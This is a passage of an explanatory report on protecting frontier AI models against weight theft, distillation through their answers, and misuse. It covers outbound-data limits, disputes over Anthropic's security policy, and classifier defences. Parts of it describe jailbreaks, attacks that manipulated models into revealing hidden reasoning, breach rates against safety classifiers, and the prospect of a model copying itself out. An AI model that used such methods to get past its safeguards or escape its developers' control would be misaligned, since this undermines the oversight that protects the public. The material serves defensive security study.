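Another limit of attestation is that several approved programs may each be harmless but leak data in combination, which current chips cannot prevent. One possible remedy is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip controls its own memory and attests to the order of its tasks. Developers could instead restrict the chip to larger programs that they have verified cannot leak data, alone or together. This would not require new hardware, but it could be more complicated for them.

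### Limits on outbound data

The size of the weights helps the defender. A password fits in a text message, but the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If a developer limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, copying them out takes at least

*T* = *S* / *B*,

where *S* is the size of the weights and *B* is the maximum rate. For a 1-terabyte model (10¹² bytes), this gives:

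| Maximum outbound rate | Time for the whole model to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | About 17 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | About 12 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | About 3 years |

The limit only slows a theft, so someone has to notice it before it is complete. If a security team needs 30 days to spot unusual traffic, a limit of 1 megabyte a second is too loose, because a thief could copy the whole model in 12 days. At 10 kilobytes a second, the thief would have less than 3% of it after 30 days.

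This defence assumes that legitimate outputs are far smaller than the weights. That is reasonable for a research cluster that sends out test scores and charts, but less so for a popular public service. If a million people each receive 200 bytes of text a second, the service sends out 200 megabytes a second, enough to transfer a terabyte in under an hour and a half. The developer therefore has to set limits for small groups of machines. If the same traffic is spread evenly over 1,000 groups, each group needs only 200 kilobytes a second, and a terabyte would take about 58 days to leave any one of them.

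Network limits also do nothing to stop a person who walks out with a disk, so they have to be combined with physical security.

### What Anthropic put in place in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections against theft of model weights and certain kinds of misuse. It adopted them as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them.

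Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights, allowlisting on employees' devices and "preliminary" limits on outbound data. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests weights are leaving. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even thieves who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. Setting the limits had already forced the company to learn what data normally left its systems.

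The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. In its full report on ASL-3, Anthropic acknowledged that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out these protections. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers ASL-3 had to stop. The revised text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It defined sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access.

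Critics objected that Anthropic's revised policy left a gap at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run its models. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage, yet an executive at one of these companies might be able to order staff to examine the machines. Anthropic's employees replied that the policy did not cover this threat because it excluded sophisticated insiders. They also said that ASL-3 protections applied in cloud environments as elsewhere, and doubted that a cloud company would try to steal the weights.

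The disagreement was largely about the word "insider". The critics thought most readers would take it to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 people with the relevant access. They estimated that including cloud providers' staff would raise the number to 2,000 or 3,000. One Anthropic employee disputed this because he or she had understood the exclusion to cover people authorised to access the weights themselves. On that reading, Anthropic had still promised to stop a data centre technician who lacked such authorisation. But the footnote referred to access to systems, which a technician may well have.

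The critics had the better argument about the wording, but whether a cloud company could steal the weights depends on controls that Anthropic has not published in detail. Confidential computing is designed to protect data from the owner of the machine. However, commercial versions exclude certain physical attacks from the threats they cover, and data centre staff are unusually well placed to carry out those attacks.

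### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic had found its earlier lists of required controls too rigid, so it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. It has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is built around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety goals, and regular risk reports.

Anthropic's February risk report kept the main exclusions from ASL-3, which does not have to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, or sophisticated insiders. The report still defines a sophisticated insider by access to systems that process weights, regardless of who employs the person, so the dispute over cloud staff remains unresolved.

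The same report lists ten controls. Some make stolen passwords less useful. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations. Anthropic listed ten controls again in August but redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell which controls have weaknesses.

The August report concedes that no leading developer, including Anthropic, can stop the most sophisticated insiders and state attackers. According to a summary by ai.rud.is, it also gives reasons to expect the problem to get worse. Developers keep adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and more capable models attract more skilled thieves. Better defences against copying a model through its answers also make stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

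The policy sets a higher standard for the industry than Anthropic promises to meet alone. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it recommends that the industry keep weight theft from significantly increasing the risk of catastrophe, even when malicious insiders have high levels of access. Anthropic itself plans "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, which it plans to finish before its models can double the pace of AI progress. It reported in April that the projects had begun.

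### The 2026 draft for SL5

The draft SL5 standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Security staff from leading AI companies contributed to it but do not necessarily endorse all of it. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and chips.

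It assumes the attacker is a state operation in RAND's most capable class, with expertise years ahead of public research and access to systems the state has built up over decades. It is mainly meant to protect a model close to automating AI research. A state that stole such a model could use it to develop better ones, so the theft could be worth far more than the model's sales to customers.

Thiergart and colleagues propose doing all work on protected models on an "air-gapped" network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network may cover several sites joined by encrypted links. Each link would use two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the traffic.

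Within this network, the weights would stay in smaller "weight enclaves". Training, running the model and studying its internals all require direct access to the weights, so they would happen inside an enclave, where only tested and signed code could run. Other research would happen on the wider isolated network. Each enclave would have a physical limit on outbound data that would hold even if an attacker controlled all the software inside. Anything too large for that limit would have to leave on an encrypted disk.

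The buildings would follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding to keep signals from leaking out and double doors that stop one person from following another in. Entering the most protected areas would require two people. Employees with the most access would undergo interviews and intensive monitoring, and accept restrictions after leaving the company.

### What isolation would cost researchers

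The outbound limit also affects the developer, because data centres that train one model together have to exchange large updates. At 10 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte update would take about three years to send. One speculative option in the draft is for sites to exchange updates once a day by transporting disks. According to the draft, this might require very different training methods, and training across several sites may prove infeasible.

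Everyday work would also slow down. Researchers couldn't download software libraries or datasets directly from the internet, and new code would have to be tested and signed before it could run in an enclave. Customers couldn't reach a model on the isolated network, so a company would have to keep its protected models for internal use or serve copies from somewhere less secure. The task force expects internal research to become more valuable than sales. If it is wrong, SL5 would cost companies much of the income from their best models.

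The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet employees well enough without government help, and whether even two encryption devices can secure a long-distance link against a state. If the devices cannot, the case for moving large amounts of data on disks becomes stronger. The draft also counts a model that might copy itself out as an insider threat, but postpones protections designed specifically for that threat.

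### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Its sources for the rating were two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully" at SL3.

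Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since reviewers outside a company may miss controls, which would make their rating too low, or weaknesses, which would make it too high. But inside access would matter most to a close decision between SL2 and SL3. It would be unlikely to change the conclusion about states, because Anthropic's August report puts the most sophisticated state attackers out of scope. The report also excludes sophisticated insiders, which makes a rating below SL3 plausible, since RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders. There is much less public evidence about OpenAI, so its rating depends more on the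 unnamed sources and on Rosen.

### Protecting research ideas

A rival that can't steal a model may still steal the knowledge needed to build one. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. They identified 44 ways to steal these insights, grouped like RAND's into nine categories, and proposed five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for RAND's five classes of attacker.

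Ideas are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories rather than stored in one large file. Limits on outbound data do almost nothing to protect them. With a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, someone could send out a 5-kilobyte description of a new training method in half a second, and an employee could explain it in conversation without using the network.

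Office software can also expose AI companies to theft. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 white-hat hackers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through flaws in other companies' products. OpenAI also relies heavily on Slack. Thieves could find valuable ideas in staff messages even if the weights are kept in a locked building.

The RAND researchers' main remedy is compartmentalisation, giving people only the ideas they need for their work so that one leak exposes only some of them. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend normal company security. ISL3 adds formal classification of ideas, separate networks and stronger controls on insiders. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication, and some of these measures might need years of preparation and government support.

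Some companies have begun to guard against espionage. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and Meta bars its other staff from the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Anthropic has warned investors that people apply for its jobs under false identities.

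Compartments make research less efficient. A team that cannot see another team's failed experiment may repeat it, and a useful idea may never reach the person who could improve it. Under the framework, each organisation decides which ideas to protect despite this loss of efficiency. Strict secrecy is easier to justify for a few methods that give a large advantage than for everything a laboratory learns.

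### Is SL5 worth the cost?

The case for SL5 is strongest for a model that could speed up AI research. Suppose a developer is a year ahead of a rival state, and SL5 would make a year's work take 10% longer. The developer would certainly lose about five weeks of its lead, but a theft could eliminate the whole lead. Judged only by its effect on the lead, SL5 would be worth adopting if it reduced the chance of theft by more than 10 percentage points, or by more than 50 points if it made the work take 50% longer. Harm to the public from a stolen model would strengthen the case in both examples.

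The argument therefore depends heavily on the size of the slowdown, which is hard to estimate before anyone has run a leading laboratory this way. A company that accepts the slowdown alone may also fall behind its competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks AI companies could do much more about security and should be required to. A common requirement would reduce the disadvantage for careful companies, at least in countries that enforced it.

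The case for protecting weights is much weaker when a model is only slightly better than those anyone can download, because a thief would gain little. The draft allows for this by applying its strictest controls only to models that the developer designates as dangerous or valuable enough. But the developer also pays for those controls, so it has a reason to designate too few models.

A private company may be unable to reach SL5, however much it spends. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it cited RAND's conclusion that SL5 was not yet possible and would require help from the national security community (Anthropic, 2026). Companies can build shielded rooms and buy encryption devices, but they don't have a government's intelligence about foreign spies or its legal powers to investigate job applicants. They also depend on chip makers for hardware protections that take years to develop.

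These doubts are a good reason not to promise SL5, but not a reason to delay all preparation for it. Secure buildings and better chips would make theft harder even at SL4, and a company could not add them quickly once it decided it needed them. The most disruptive restrictions on research can wait until a model warrants them. Government help with vetting is harder to postpone, because officials and companies would first have to agree on who may work on the models and who decides this.

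## How are models protected against copying through their answers?

Anyone with an account can collect a model's answers, so a developer can lose much of the value of its weights even if it keeps them in a shielded building. This kind of copying, called extraction, can target the model's abilities, its parameters or its training data.

### What answers can reveal

Distillation copies a stronger model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek measured the effect on models it was free to use. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own much larger R1 model. The Qwen model scored 72.6% on a 2024 US mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained the original Qwen model by rewarding correct solutions to practice problems, it scored only 47.0%.

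The best-known result on parameters comes from *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two OpenAI models, in a mathematically equivalent form, for under $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. One layer is not enough for a working copy of a model, and OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to make the attack harder.

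The standard result on training data comes from *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages that the model had memorised word for word. Some contained people's contact details.

A model can also leak whether a record was in its training data. Inferring this is called membership inference, and it can do harm by itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, learning that someone's record was included would reveal the diagnosis. The attack is fairly weak against large language models so far. Hayes and colleagues (2025) found that even strong versions scored below 0.7 in practical settings, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

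### The September 2026 advisory

Distillation causes the most concern of the three, because rivals can use it to catch up. In the main official accusation, a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but describe it as the core of these companies' development strategy.

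As evidence, the advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly used and the skills it wanted to copy. Moonshot, for example, allegedly trained its Kimi-K3 model on data from Claude Fable 5. Outsiders can't check this list without the account records behind it. The agencies place DeepSeek's alleged copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

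Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic traced them through internet addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

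Anthropic made two further accusations against Alibaba, reported in Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* and The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The table shows the number of exchanges, each a request and its answer.

| Company accused | Anthropic's announcement | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
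| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in making these claims. But according to Just Security, OpenAI gave a congressional committee a similar account of DeepSeek, which makes it less likely that Anthropic misread its own records.

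### How China responded

Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July, when US officials raised it at a meeting in Chengdu, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. After the advisory, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

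Chinese developers have discussed some of this work openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. One was an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. There is therefore little doubt that the practice occurs, but the two sides disagree about its scale, whether it was permitted and what to call it.

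### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary technique?

US politicians increasingly describe copying a model through its answers as theft. In April 2026 a White House memo accused foreign entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns, and a House of Representatives committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. In Chengdu, however, US officials said only that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property.

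Distillation is not illegal in itself, as AsiaOne notes. Developers distil their own models to make cheaper ones, and the licences of many open-weight models allow it. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. A customer who ignores these terms breaks a contract. But the comparison with stealing a weights file is weak, because the customer paid for the answers and the developer still has its model.

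The legal case against copying is stronger when it concerns how someone got access, because paying with a stolen card is a crime whatever the buyer does with the answers. Anthropic's September report described stolen credit cards and illegally obtained keys, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

American companies can also look inconsistent when they complain about copying, though that doesn't excuse fraud. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The Center for Data Innovation warns that a badly drafted new law might stop US developers from using distillation while foreign developers continue to use it.

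### How much did it narrow the gap?

A US official told Reuters that the government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The public evidence is not enough to determine how much copying has improved Chinese models. CNAS explains that a direct test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and would require data that outsiders don't have. Chinese models do better on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. This could be because developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy, or because they concentrated on skills that customers pay for.

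CNAS argues that well-run companies would not invest so much in distillation if it didn't work. Their investment is good evidence that distillation has some benefit, but little evidence of how much. DeepSeek's experiment shows that the benefit can be large when a small model learns from a much stronger one. It doesn't show that distillation alone can produce a leading model, which still needs a strong base model and a lot of computing.

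### Why one request reveals so little

Developers have to recognise distillation before they can stop it, which is hard when the requests look ordinary. For example, a request to analyse a dataset and explain every step is normal for an analyst, but the answer is equally useful for training a rival model. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, points out that each common method of unauthorised distillation also has harmless uses.

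Developers detect copying by looking for patterns across many requests. Tens of thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill, sent from hundreds of accounts with the same payment details, are much stronger evidence of copying than any single prompt. CNAS groups the signals into what the requester asks, who they are, where the traffic comes from and how the account behaves over time.

Operators of distillation campaigns try to make the pattern of their requests harder to detect. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A campaign can also spread its requests over several companies. If it reaches Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, Amazon receives the requests and Anthropic may see little or nothing, because Amazon promises customers not to share their inputs and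 outputs with model providers. Dropping that promise would harm legitimate customers, such as hospitals and law firms, that it also protects.

### Usage limits, identity checks and detection

Limits on usage raise the number of accounts a campaign needs. To collect *N* exchanges in *D* days when each account may make *r* a day, it needs

*N* / (*r* × *D*)

accounts. For 16 million exchanges in 30 days, a limit of 100 a day would require about 5,300 accounts. A network with 20,000 accounts would need only about 27 exchanges a day from each, and a limit that low would drive away many genuine customers.

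Limits therefore work best if accounts are hard to get. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to open fraudulent accounts. The stricter checks burden students and small companies, who usually have the fewest documents to prove who they are.

Detection also produces false alarms. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of those but flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 21,600 distiller accounts and almost 100,000 innocent ones. Combining several signals can improve these figures.

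In their advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the copied data is less useful. This is risky because a customer flagged by mistake would pay for worse answers without knowing it, and so could not appeal. Closing an account is harsher, but the customer notices. The agencies also want companies to share intelligence, which would help reveal campaigns spread over several services but would mean passing on information about customers.

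### Conversations that someone else started

Account controls work much less well when a distiller gets conversations from other people. According to ClawBeat, Anthropic's September report described companies buying transcripts from resellers and silently passing their own customers' requests to Claude. A transcript may come from a programmer who had a valid account, was solving a real problem and didn't know the conversation would be sold, so nothing about the original request would look suspicious.

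The developer may not have a contract with the buyer either, so its terms of use are harder to enforce. It could forbid users from sharing conversations, but people have good reasons to publish them, such as showing colleagues how they solved a problem. Once one company has released a model trained on copied answers, others can also distil from that model without using the American developer's service.

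### Hiding the reasoning

Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This reasoning is especially useful for training other models because it includes abandoned approaches and corrections as well as the result. Several developers therefore hide it and show users only a summary, or nothing. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's tests on programming and defensive security, models trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries.

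Hidden reasoning has leaked repeatedly. In August 2026, researchers showed that they could recover it from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published the following month, describes an organised attempt to extract it that had begun by early July. The operators manipulated the models into revealing their reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

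In October the security company Xint reported another flaw, which let someone take encrypted records of one OpenAI model's reasoning and pass them to another model that would reveal them. OpenAI had added protections in August, but they did not cover the feature involved. According to Xint, OpenAI confirmed the problem, fixed it on 23 October and paid a $6,000 reward. Mascellino (2026) notes in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that OpenAI did not publicly describe the fix and that Xint did not report training a model on what it recovered.

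In November, OpenAI reported that in its own tests, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attackers had the same success rates, collecting 100,000 records would take about 185,000 attempts on the older model and 50 million on the newer one, which would be far easier to notice. But a test can include only the attacks its designers think of, and OpenAI's earlier protections had missed the October flaw.

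Customers bear much of the burden of this defence. O’Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need to see it to notice when an agent is going wrong, ideally before it does something destructive.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. A student model trained on the watermarked text can pick up traces of the pattern, which may help prove copying afterwards but cannot prevent it. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues detected these traces in an open-weight student model even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked. The probability of such a strong result by chance was below 1 in 100,000.

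Pan and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, that a distiller could remove the inherited watermark and keep the copied knowledge. Watermarks may therefore catch careless copiers but are unlikely to prove copying by a company that expects them.

### Protecting the training data

None of these measures gives the people in the training data a guarantee. Developers can reduce memorisation by deleting personal details and repeated passages before training, but they will miss some. Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit instead. A training method *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of models that training might produce,

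Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result only slightly. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Developers achieve this during training by limiting how much each example can change the model and by adding random noise.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters published in 2025. With ε = 2, including a particular record could make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. Google detected no memorisation in its tests, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covered each 1,024-token passage separately, so it was weaker for a fact that appeared in many passages. A hospital might accept the lower performance to protect its patients,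 but a company competing to sell the most capable model probably would not.

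## How are models protected against misuse by the people who use them?

Locking up a model's weights does nothing to stop a paying customer from misusing it. Developers therefore combine several layers of protection:

| Layer | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Customers who would obey a clear rule | Anyone willing to break it |
| Trained refusal | Openly harmful requests | Jailbreaks and false claims of permission |
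| Filters on inputs and outputs | Many jailbreaks, even after an answer has begun | New kinds of jailbreak, and projects split into innocent-looking requests |
| Account monitoring | Patterns across many requests | Harm done before anyone notices the pattern |
| Vetted access | Strangers who want sensitive abilities | Dishonest approved users and stolen accounts |
| Rapid repair | Repeated use of a known jailbreak | The first use of it |

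A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold.

### Usage policies and trained refusal

A usage policy lists what customers may not do. It gives the developer grounds for closing an account, and engineers use it to decide what the other layers of protection should detect, but it doesn't block misuse by itself. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference even for security professionals the company has vetted.

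Developers also train the model itself to decline harmful requests. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, and it can work on subjects for which nobody has built a filter. Its main weakness is that the model usually has to judge a request from the conversation alone. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, may type the same request as a criminal. Newer models are not always harder to fool. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5.

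### Constitutional classifiers

A classifier is a model, usually a smaller one, that sorts text into categories such as allowed and forbidden. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trained classifiers to guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Explaining high-school chemistry was permitted, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals was forbidden.
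2. A language model without trained refusals wrote example questions and answers for each subject.
3. Software translated, reworded and disguised the examples, and the researchers added harmless text so that the classifiers would also learn what to let through.
4. They trained one classifier to read the user's input and another to read the answer as the model wrote it. Either could block the exchange, and the second could stop an answer partway.

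If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples.

The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat the safeguards on most questions in a subject. Building a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner can't tell which answers are wrong, so a jailbreak that works on one question is much less useful than one that works reliably for every step.

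Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by a classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the service, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it. A perfect classifier would not have prevented this, so testers need to attack the whole service.

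The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers built a version that used less compute and covered chemical weapons, and tested it automatically. The best-known results come from these two systems. The later version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that it had not seen in training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more compute.

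Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the same comparison as a fall in the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It adds that one person found a universal jailbreak in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses.

### Why most alarms are false

A filter can be very accurate and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

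- True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than 1% of the filter's alarms are correct, because there are 100,000 times as many harmless requests as harmful ones and the filter wrongly flags a small share of the harmless ones. At five minutes per alarm, a person would take about 840 hours to review them all.

Developers therefore send flagged requests to a second, more careful filter. If this filter catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it leaves about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half the remaining alarms are correct. But the two filters together miss about ten harmful requests, compared with five for the first filter alone.

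The developer can reduce these misses by making the first filter more sensitive. A false alarm at that stage uses a little extra computing but doesn't cause a refusal, so the developer can accept many of them. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same harmless requests, such as chemistry homework, the second check removes far fewer false alarms.

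The more a response to suspected misuse could harm an innocent customer, the more certain the developer needs to be before taking it. Refusing one answer does little harm, but closing the account or reporting the person to the police could do serious harm.

### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next system, which was built around this kind of two-stage check. In the original design, one classifier checked the question and another checked the answer. Attackers had found ways to make the question and the answer look harmless separately, so the new classifier checks them together. In tests, this cut the rate of serious breaches by more than half, but it cost 50% more to run.

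To reduce the cost, the researchers added a "probe" as the first stage. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe reuses these to estimate the probability that the exchange is harmful:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts any score to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers averaged the score over several tokens so that one alarming word would not trigger it.

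A probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already done most of it. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need an estimated 377,000 or so operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations.

If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a larger classifier. The final decision uses both scores:

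*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

Combining them works well because they tend to make different mistakes. Pairing two ordinary classifiers helped less because they agreed with each other more often.

Anthropic tried the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, the 10 million requests in the example would lead to 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals. If 100 of them were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would still be mistakes.

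The researchers compared four designs. They counted a breach as "high-risk" when one attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk breaches | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
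| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves a large amount of computing. Anthropic puts the extra computing it needs at roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third when compared with the separate classifiers in this table.

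The breach evidence also doesn't establish that the final system is the strongest, though it may well be. The system had one high-risk breach in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest design's rate, that many attempts would produce about 3.7 on average, and if breaches occurred independently, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Published defences often do worse against attackers who adapt to them, so one test without a breach is limited reassurance.

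Even a successful jailbreak may make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one method of disguise and to 32% with another. That makes some jailbreaks much less useful for difficult work, but the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce performance less.

### What ASL-3 added in May 2025

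*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the layers of protection Anthropic added around these classifiers when it released Claude Opus 4. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower monitoring programs examined stored conversations afterwards. Because no customer was waiting, these programs could use more computing power and be more accurate, but they could not stop an answer already sent.

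A bug bounty rewarded outsiders who reported universal jailbreaks, and specialist companies watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks on offer. Anthropic could also exempt vetted organisations from some filters and still monitor their use.

Anthropic designed these measures for a narrow purpose, which did not include hiding single facts that are easy to find, such as a chemical formula, or stopping jailbreaks that work on only a few questions. They were also not meant to stop a fraudster from getting convincing letters, so Anthropic still had to rely on its usage policy, trained refusal and ordinary account checks for that.

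### Fable 5 and the safety margin

By June 2026 Anthropic considered such narrow filters insufficient for its most capable models, and it released one model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), anyone could use Fable 5, which had new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and was available only to selected organisations.

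When a classifier detects a covered request, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers it and the user receives a notice. The developer therefore withholds only the extra ability that it considers dangerous. SC Media reports that Fable 5's safeguards also screen the model's activations before using a classifier.

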